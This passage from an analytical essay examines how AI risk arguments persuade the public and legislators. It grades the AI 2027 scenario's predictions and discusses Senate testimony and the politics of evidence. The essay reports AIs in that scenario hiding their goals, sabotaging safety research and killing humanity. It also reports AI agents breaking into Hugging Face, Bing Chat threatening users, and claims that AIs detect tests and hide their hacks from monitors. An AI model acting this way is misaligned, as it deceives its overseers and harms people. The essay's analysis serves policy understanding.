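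The team ran two randomized experiments. The first, with 1,007 adults, concerned science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a specialist appointment that was 14 months away because of cuts to grants for training specialists. Another read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer went away after a new immunotherapy. A third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second, with 894 adults, followed the same plan for a cyberattack on satellites, using a scenario from a NATO workshop as the expert-written story.

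The researchers measured how close the issue felt to people's own lives and how much they supported policies to address it. The table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the people who wrote about themselves scored.

| Compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: policy support | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
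| Writing an unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The effect of 0.54 means that if we chose one person at random from each group, the one who wrote about a satellite attack on their own life would support the policies more than the one who read the NATO scenario about 65% of the time. This effect is large for a choice of presentation, since the median effect in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review was equivalent to about 0.2. The effect on support for science funding was much smaller. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed their measure of policy support between the experiments, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

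The personal story had the most effect on people who knew little about science funding. It raised their policy support by 0.32 compared with the expert's story, while the effect on better-informed people was close to zero. Newcomers at Nate Soares's Harvard talk showed a similar pattern. The expert's story was about a cure and the personal story was about a delayed appointment, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from making the story personal.

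The experiments did not test whether participants became better at judging how likely these events are. Imagining a day without satellite navigation shows a person how much harm an attack would do, which is useful when people have ignored a real risk, but it gives them no evidence about whether an attack will happen. An AI company could use the same technique by having voters write about a parent who dies because regulation delayed an AI-designed drug. The technique probably works about equally well for either side, whichever is right, so readers of such a story should not raise their probability because the event now feels close.

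### The story in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he had written a scenario about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed, though that blog belongs to Alexander. The other authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first in a forecasting program run by the research organization RAND, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

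The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, its AIs make its progress on AI software 50% faster. By early 2027, they do almost all of its programming, and China has stolen the leading model. The AIs then improve themselves so quickly that OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff find signs that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them safe, an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

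The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going. The AIs pass their own goals to their successors, run a fast-growing robot economy, and make what looks like a peace deal with China's AIs. In 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, and the American AIs do what people intend. Even in this ending, very few people may end up holding power.

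*AI 2027* attracted more attention than Lifland expected, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. Critics objected that it was fiction presented as a forecast. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. Others complained that the spying and the arms race read like a thriller and left readers more worried about China than about whether anyone can control the AI.

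The authors intended the story as a forecast, since they give their goal as "predictive accuracy," but they did not think every event in it was likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they tried to choose the most likely option on the most important points and then had to fill in details they knew to be improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. They therefore thought the most memorable event in the race ending was only about as likely as not, even if everything before it came true.

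### Why the likeliest steps do not make the likeliest story

A scenario made up only of likely steps would also be unrealistic. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, yet there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once in three years. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, but he knew that each one gives critics something to attack.

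A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared this to a picture in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white. The most likely picture is all black, but almost every picture generated this way is about half white.

A similar problem affects dates. Suppose a scenario has five stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 20% chance of taking 12. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length gets a total of 15 months. The average total is 28.5 months, and there is only about a 3% chance that all five stages take 3 months. A stage can finish only a little early but can run very late, so a scenario that uses the most likely length for each stage usually moves too fast. A reassuring scenario can make the opposite mistake by assuming that every obstacle delays AI for as long as it has delayed other technologies.

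### What a concrete story is good for

Lifland's main defense is that many people had said AI might take over but had not worked out how it would happen. Writing out each step forces an author to make the parts fit together. When the team tried to write a good ending in which humanity had ample time to make AI safe, they could not find believable government decisions that would allow it, so in the slowdown ending humanity has to get lucky. Their failure is evidence of how hard they found the problem, though other writers might have found a way.

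People can also check a concrete story against what happens. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and they put numbers and dates in theirs. Few other AI risk cases, alarming or reassuring, give people as much to check. This doesn't justify telling a detailed story if readers remember it and nobody checks it, but several people have graded *AI 2027*.

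### How its predictions have done

The earliest detailed check came from a reader in October 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that the scenario's predictions for August had come true about a month late. The predicted score for AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 85%, and the best actual score at the end of September was 82%.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) grades the same prediction more harshly. It counts the best score in mid-2025 as 74.5%, up from 72% when the scenario came out, so progress was about a fifth of what the scenario predicted. The two assessments differ partly because of the cutoff date and partly because of whether they count scores that companies get by running many attempts and choosing the best. Whether a prediction looks nearly right or badly wrong can depend on scoring rules that nobody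 set in advance.

The February review compared how fast each measure had moved with the pace in the story, and put overall progress at about 65% of that pace. At that rate, an event the story places a year after publication would happen after about 18 months. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation rose to $500 billion some months late. The leading American companies were much closer together than in the story, with gaps of zero to two months instead of three to nine.

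The result depends on how the authors averaged. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. The comparison with METR's time horizons also depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that many people had seen. The authors also judged most of the story's non-numerical claims to be on pace, but admitted that some had already been true when they published them.

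Outsiders published two more assessments in April 2026. *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions and lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure of 51% combines the 27 that are confirmed, ahead or on track, but only the 14 confirmed predictions had come true. It also reports that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late. Predictions about security did better. In the scenario, a model could hack at a dangerous level in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

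FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had been the most cautious contributors to the scenario's timelines forecast, and who were struck by the parallels between the story and real events. In the story, hacking ability emerges as a side effect of training in coding, and a company keeps a dangerous model from the public. Both happened with Mythos. In a looser parallel, the story's government involvement leads to "AI safety sympathizers" losing influence or their jobs inside the leading company in May 2027. In February 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of its terms, and a judge later blocked the label. A reader who already finds the story convincing will count this as a success, while a skeptic can say that the events and the people involved were different. FutureSearch acknowledges that it is hard to measure how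 many details of a story were right.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what the group counted, because it dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The group named two clear misses. The scenario had China's leadership merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a top priority in mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened. The public also paid less attention to AI than the group had predicted, according to the survey it had chosen. The group called this its biggest predictive error but wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to its members much more prominent than a year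 earlier. People who work on AI all day are poorly placed to judge public attention from their own impressions, so the survey deserves more weight.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that events were ahead of the scenario on one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. If so, AI was accelerating AI research five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead could be much larger or nonexistent.

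The authors graded themselves in February, August and November. They published their method, mostly admitted their misses, and in February chose a less flattering average than they could have. But they also decided which predictions to count and what counted as a match. The outside graders were not neutral either. *Checking in on AI-2027* and the tracker both came from readers whom the scenario had shaken, and the tracker is partly meant to create urgency. None of these graders was a committed skeptic who had chosen the predictions in advance.

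In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts had also expected slower progress, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* erred in the same direction as the company leaders, so it may have been closer than many calmer forecasts. However, Todd scored general forecasts of AI progress, not the later events in this story.

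### The revised dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their own AGI dates both earlier and later. The table gives their median years for AGI, which they define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
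|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April change followed new measurements showing that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his threshold for full automation of coding. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch's forecast of superhuman coders moved only from 2032 to 2031.

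In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, and the team began explicitly forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. That month even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with this kind of AI would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that such an AI would likely arrive in 2027.

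The dates are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, because an automated programmer, a superhuman researcher and AGI could arrive years apart. The November date doesn't vindicate the original story, since most of the events *AI 2027* describes for 2027 have yet to happen. But it would be a mistake to keep citing the later dates from January as evidence that the authors had retreated.

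Forecasters who revise in public deserve credit, because readers can see why they changed their forecasts. But a few months of data have twice shifted the AGI dates by more than a year. A policy that makes sense only if AGI arrives in one particular year would have looked right and wrong several times since the story came out.

### A weak model and a fairly good forecast

titotal found serious faults in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and those faults remain even though the story has done fairly well so far. The team had used the model mostly as a check on the story's dates, so its errors did not carry over into the early predictions. A good first year also couldn't show whether the model's curve was right, since a plain exponential gives almost the same result that early.

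Readers should judge the model and the predictions separately. Someone who learned of the model's faults in mid-2025 had good reason to distrust the precise date but little reason to expect slow AI progress. If the grading in 2026 impressed them, they have good reason to take the authors' next predictions seriously, but not to trust the model.

The early predictions were also not very distinctive. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out that few people had considered the story's claims about 2025 radical, so even a firm skeptic might have made similar ones. If the authors' view gave a typical 2025 prediction an 80% chance of coming true and a skeptic's view gave it 60%, a success favors the authors' view by a ratio of only about 1.3. Twenty such successes are not twenty separate pieces of evidence, because one trend in AI's abilities may explain most of them. The grading provides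 evidence mostly about the pace of AI progress, and very little about whether AIs will hide their goals, take over or kill anyone.

### Checking a scenario

It helps to start by writing down the conclusion in one sentence and listing the events it needs. Everything else is color, which makes the story vivid but could change without affecting the conclusion. For *AI 2027*, suppose the conclusion is that people permanently lose control to AI. Reading the scenario this way in December 2026 gives a list like this:

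| Event in the story | Does the conclusion need it? | Could outsiders see it within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs take over most AI research at a leading company | Yes, in this version of the argument | Partly, through estimates such as METR's |
| Research then speeds up enough to produce superintelligence | Yes, though perhaps more slowly | Partly |
| The AIs have goals their developers did not intend, and hide them | Yes | Only if someone catches them and reports it |
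| Developers keep going despite warning signs | Yes | Perhaps, through a leak or an investigation |
| China steals the leading model | No, though it adds pressure to hurry | Perhaps |
| An employee leaks a memo to the *New York Times* | No | Yes |
| A biological weapon kills nearly everyone | Only if the conclusion is extinction | No |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four needed events has a 50% chance given the ones before, so all four together have about a 6% chance. If each of the other three events has a 30% chance given everything before it, the complete story has a chance of less than 0.2%. A reader who judges the conclusion by the whole story will rate it about 37 times too low, and one who is persuaded by a detail such as the leaked memo may rate it too high. The 6% is a minimum, since people could lose control in ways the story doesn't mention.

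The last column lets a reader test the scenario. The most useful events to list there are ones that the scenario includes and its critics do not expect. Another rise in test scores is a poor choice because critics expect it too. A company running its research almost entirely with AIs by the end of 2027 is a much better one, if the reader also notes what evidence would count and who will judge it. Reassuring scenarios need the same treatment. A scenario in which hospitals, courts and regulators absorb AI over several decades depends on AI research not speeding up sharply, and whether it does may be partly visible within a year.

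The list should exist before the results come in. Otherwise an author can dismiss a failed prediction as color, and a critic can call any failed detail essential. China's absence from the 2026 news, for example, counts against the story's account of the arms race, but much less against the claim about losing control, because American companies are already racing one another. The method can also mislead a careful reader, because the steps that matter most may be the hardest to see from outside. If no company reports an AI with hidden goals next year, the AIs may have none or the tests may have missed them, so the reader needs to know how good the tests were before taking much comfort.

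## How policymakers weigh AI risk cases

Most experiments on persuasion use members of the public. Officials may respond differently because they have staff to check claims and regularly hear from people whose job is to persuade them. A few researchers have run experiments on officials, and recent events in the US Congress show how some officials react to real warnings about AI.

### Getting a legislator's attention

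In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six emails at random. Some told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank. Each of these three types came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and society. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for state legislators.

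*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Legislators in both parties responded as much to the ethical version as to the economic one.

These increases are relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others. "Engagement" meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it, and a staff member could have clicked the link. Schiff and Schiff did not measure beliefs or votes, although they have described the stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information. They ran the study a year before ChatGPT came out, and their stories concerned events such as a wrongful arrest, which are much easier to picture than human extinction.

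Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states with less experience with AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information may need it most. A story is useful when it gets a newcomer to open a sound briefing, but it can get them to open a bad one just as easily.

The subject of a message can also affect whether politicians look at it. In an experiment in *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, researchers emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election and offered them a report on either public schools or climate change. About 27% clicked on the schools report and 23% on the climate one. The researchers had expected the schools report to get more clicks because most people have direct experience of schools. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe, so politicians are probably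 less likely to look at warnings about one.

Changing what legislators do is harder than getting them to click. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on 16 real bills. He briefed each legislator on four of the bills, chosen at random, so that he could compare the positions of briefed and unbriefed legislators on each bill. The center presents the work as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. But other field experiments, in which lobbyists gave policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators, suggest that expertise alone does not reliably change their behavior.

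### Giving officials numbers instead of words

Intelligence agencies often describe risks in words such as "likely". In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. One reason for such rules is the fear that a number will make a guess look scientific and encourage officials to act on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same worry about p(doom) estimates.

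*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports an experiment on whether stating probabilities as numbers or words changes officials' support for military action. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US officers around the rank of colonel. They read about a proposed military action, such as a raid to free three hostages. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The other group read 65% and 80% instead. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information. The table shows the average answers of the 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario.

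| | Probabilities in words | Probabilities in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the raid | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Reading probabilities as numbers rather than words made these officials more cautious, though critics of numbers had feared the opposite. About 63% of the time, a randomly chosen official who read words would support the raid more than one who read numbers. The other 208 officials read three different scenarios, with probabilities that made the action look good, bad or in between. Numbers lowered their support by almost a point in the same version of the hostage scenario, but by only 0.10 across all the scenarios, which could easily be chance. The effect on officials is therefore well supported for one scenario and uncertain for others. Support fell more consistently among 1,458 members of the public who took the same survey online.

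One possible explanation is that numbers let people calculate a plan's overall chance of success. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of getting them out, the plan has a 52% chance of working. Calling the first step "likely" and the second "very likely" makes the plan sound better than that. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the officials were thinking more carefully or disliked basing decisions on numbers.

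The result only partly addresses the worry about p(doom). The numbers in the experiment mostly described how well a risky action would work, while p(doom) describes a danger that some action might prevent. If numbers make an official more cautious, that caution could apply either to AI or to regulating it.

The 208 officials also made their own probability estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases. The loss of accuracy came mainly from the weakest forecasters, and the better half showed no reliable difference.

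Officials who write down their own p(doom) may well state it too confidently, but training seems to help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of uncertainty.

### AI risk cases in Washington

In a May 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue while America stopped. One critic of *AI 2027* took this answer as proof that the scenario had failed, since its arms race seemed to have affected Vance more than the danger of losing control. Another reader was impressed that a vice president had not dismissed a pause outright. The interview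 doesn't show which of them is right, because American officials had worried about competition with China long before the scenario came out.

Officials also comment on documents they have not finished. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) with many warnings about AI. Scanlon, in *Vance says Pope Leo's new encyclical 'sounds very profound'*, reports that Vance, a Catholic who favors AI development, praised it before reading all of it. He had seen "bits and pieces" and some summaries, according to an NBC News story that the blogger intuitivefred888 (2026) reposted. A summary may have dropped the author's hedges, so an adviser should find out how much of the original an official has read.

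The largest reaction so far came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, though Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reports that this followed years of limited action.

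Coxon's warning made AI risk an urgent subject, but its content did not determine which policies members of Congress chose in response. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Representative Nathaniel Moran called for caution so that AI could "flourish".

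*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley cited recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his inquiry into OpenAI. He was investigating the company because its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, during a test in July. Hawley wants AI developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Liability is a natural remedy for a hacked company, and it may make developers more careful in general, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. When an official cites an extinction warning to support a bill, it is worth asking how the bill would reduce that risk.

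The warning also put some officials off. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. This rule of thumb confuses the severity of a predicted outcome with the confidence of the prediction. In forecasting tournaments, claims of near certainty were associated with inaccurate forecasts. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is an extreme outcome but far from a claim of certainty. The tournaments provide no evidence that predicting a severe outcome makes a forecast less accurate.

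The same lawmaker supported a special AI committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn extensively about AI. Leaving the subject to specialists makes sense if the committee hears from people who disagree, but most members would then depend on a few colleagues to judge which cases are credible.

Other lawmakers look at motives. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*, reports growing Republican skepticism about why AI companies' leaders issue urgent warnings. A company might gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This reason for doubt is weaker for Coxon, who gave up his equity in Anthropic when he resigned. The same doubt also applies to investors who say AI is safe. Motives can help an adviser decide what to check first, but a person with a bad motive may still be right.

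Several official bodies have made alarming cases about AI. A House Intelligence Committee report warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026). The comparison is vivid, but it doesn't help policymakers decide which possible disasters to spend money on preventing, because people can call almost any surprise a failure of imagination afterward and can give the same warning about threats that never arrive.

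Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Hinton and Tegmark are among the best-known people warning about AI. People new to the subject tend to change their views most after the first good case they hear, so whoever picks the speakers has considerable influence.

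House Speaker Mike Johnson said that restricting AI too sharply could leave China ahead (*US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, Digital Journal, 2026). This is also a forecast, and it needs the same checks as Coxon's. An adviser can ask how far ahead China would get, by when, and under which restrictions.

### One witness's five minutes

On September 30, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, testified to the Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. His opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), shows what an official can and cannot learn from a short, alarming case.

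Kokotajlo gave senators a specific forecast, about a 50% chance that AI companies automate AI research by the end of 2028. He also gave them facts they could check. He said that about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and that there had been several similar incidents. He said OpenAI allowed METR to investigate only one of them and gave it six days on the premises.

The analogies are less informative. Kokotajlo compared METR's access to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidden to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The comparison makes the complaint about access clear, but it also implies that the AIs are as dangerous as dinosaurs, which is the point in dispute.

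His most important claim is that good behavior in safety tests will soon prove almost nothing. He gave three reasons: AIs increasingly know when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and they are becoming skilled enough at hacking to hide what they have done. If he is right, the danger becomes harder to disprove, but outsiders can test each reason separately, for example by measuring how often AIs behave differently when they believe nobody is watching.

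Kokotajlo also anticipated the suspicion that the companies' talk of slowing down was a ploy to shape regulation. He said this could be tested, because a real slowdown would show up as visibly slower progress toward automating research. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators at the hearing split over whether slowing down would hand China the lead, but his opening statement did not mention China. He had only five minutes to speak and submitted longer written testimony, so a senator who heard only the statement would have missed his answer to the most important objection at the hearing.

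He ended by asking for much more transparency about what happens inside AI companies and for the government to move computing power away from AI research. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for such research, and he suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

### When a small shift changes a decision

An official who finds the testimony slightly more convincing than it deserves may or may not make a worse decision as a result. Suppose that acting costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50 units if the danger is real. Acting pays when the probability of the danger, multiplied by 50, is more than 1. The threshold is therefore

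p* = cost of acting / loss prevented = 1/50 = 2%

| Probability of the danger | Expected loss prevented | Net gain from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 10 | 9 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 11.5 |

If a gripping presentation raises an official's estimate of the risk from 1.5% to 3%, the estimate crosses the threshold and the decision reverses. A rise from 20% to 25% is larger in percentage points but doesn't change the decision, because both estimates are above the threshold. The average rise in the AI Impacts poll, about 1.3 points, would be enough to take an official from 1.5% past the threshold.

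The harm from such a mistake depends on how far the correct probability is from the threshold. If the correct figure was 1.5%, acting wastes only 0.25 units on average, because the two options were nearly equal. If it was 0.1% and a story raised the official's estimate to 3%, acting wastes 0.95 units. Style does the most harm when it moves people's estimates a long way across a threshold, which is most likely with newcomers.

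Different policies also have different thresholds. The next table uses invented costs and benefits for policies like Kokotajlo's two requests.

| Policy | Cost | Loss prevented if the danger is real | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report incidents and admit investigators | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Cut the share of computing power spent on AI research | 6 | 25 | 24% |

A witness may ask for two policies that are justified at different levels of risk. An official who puts the danger at 5% should support the first and oppose the second. Raising an official's estimate from 20% to 25% would reverse the decision on the second policy, so an adviser can't say whether a persuasive chart matters until somebody has named the policy.

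Writers can influence both how probable a danger seems and how probable it must seem to justify a rule. Describing the rule as nearly harmless lowers that threshold, and dwelling on lost cures and lost jobs raises it. If the possible loss is human extinction, the threshold can fall so low that almost any probability seems to justify almost any action. This reasoning assumes that the rule helps. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If they are right about a particular restriction, no probability of danger can justify it, because it prevents no loss.

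### How much evidence to demand

Some officials respond to this kind of calculation by refusing to act on speculative probabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom did so in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. In his veto message, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until researchers understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

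*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues that demanding such strong evidence can prevent it from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. The restrictions on METR's investigation of OpenAI are a newer example of a company limiting access to evidence.

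Evidence also builds up faster for harms that are easy to measure or have already happened. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights would occur about 39% of the time if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but only about once in 500 tries if each had a one-in-two chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence against a moderate risk and very strong evidence against a large one. Similarly, the years in which AI has not caused mass casualties are strong evidence against the view that catastrophe was likely by now, but hardly any evidence against an estimate of 1% a year.

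Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess who made three calls for more evidence. One came from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from Lofgren's letter. The three are strikingly similar, but that doesn't show Lofgren was wrong. Casper and colleagues chose the two historical examples because waiting turned out badly. People also asked for more evidence when the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the following decade, and they were right to. To find out how often such calls are mistaken, someone would have to collect cases where the alarm was false as well as cases where it was true.

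The researchers make a similar point about conflicts of interest. Seventeen academics wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, and five of them, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note added later said some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers deserved to know about these ties, which are a good reason to check the article's claims, but the other twelve authors held the same view.

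The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The seventeen academics wanted a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive regulation, or rules about what developers may do with their systems. But they want governments to proceed with process regulation, or rules about how developers work, because it produces information. They list 15 measures, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents, letting outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the United States had adopted one.

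The remaining dispute is mostly about whether process rules are as light a burden as Casper and colleagues say. They call the main drawback of registration, some unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible" next to the large-scale risks from AI. That comparison leaves out how likely the risks are and how much the paperwork would reduce them. They also acknowledge that information from process rules could lead to stricter rules later, but they think a democracy should not avoid information for that reason.

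The decision to wait depends mainly on whether evidence will arrive in time. In the earlier example, acting costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50. Suppose the danger has a 3% chance of being real and, if it is real, a 10% chance of causing the loss within a year.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act now | 1.00 |
| Wait a year for a study that settles whether the danger is real | 0.18 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then act | 1.15 |

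Waiting is by far the best choice if the study works, because the first-year loss averages only 0.15 (3% × 10% × 50) and the official then acts only in the rare case where the danger is real. If the study reveals nothing, waiting is the worst choice. Waiting for more evidence therefore makes sense for people who expect AI to give clear warnings, but not for those who agree with Kokotajlo that tests will soon prove almost nothing. Both groups have a reason to support rules that make useful evidence more likely.

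Some people change their position in response to new evidence. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who led the writing of the White House's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 in 2024. After new reasoning models impressed him, he supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. Officials who ask for more evidence can show good faith by saying in advance what evidence would be enough.

### A review procedure for a small office

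A legislator's office may have one adviser and one day to judge an AI risk case. The procedure below fits that limit, with rough time estimates for a document of about 50 pages.

| Step | Staff time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the policy and estimate its threshold | 30 minutes | Someone picks costs that produce the answer they want |
| 2. Write down a probability before reading | 10 minutes | The figure is too extreme, or the adviser defends it afterward |
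| 3. Read the original and list the claims the conclusion needs | 2 hours | The adviser leaves out a step that everyone in the field takes for granted |
| 4. Check facts, charts and probabilities | 3 hours | Every fact is true, but the author chose them to mislead |
| 5. Ask a supporter and a critic one specific question each | 1 hour, plus up to a week for replies | Both experts share the same mistake |
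| 6. Update the probability, compare it with the threshold and write down what would change the decision | 30 minutes | Nobody ever looks at the note again |

The first step is to estimate a policy's cost before reading the case for the risk, because a persuasive document can change how an adviser sees both. An office that can't agree on a cost can use a range. If the policy is worth adopting when the probability of harm is above 1% on the lowest cost estimate and above 5% on the highest, an adviser who puts that probability at 20% after reading can stop arguing about the cost.

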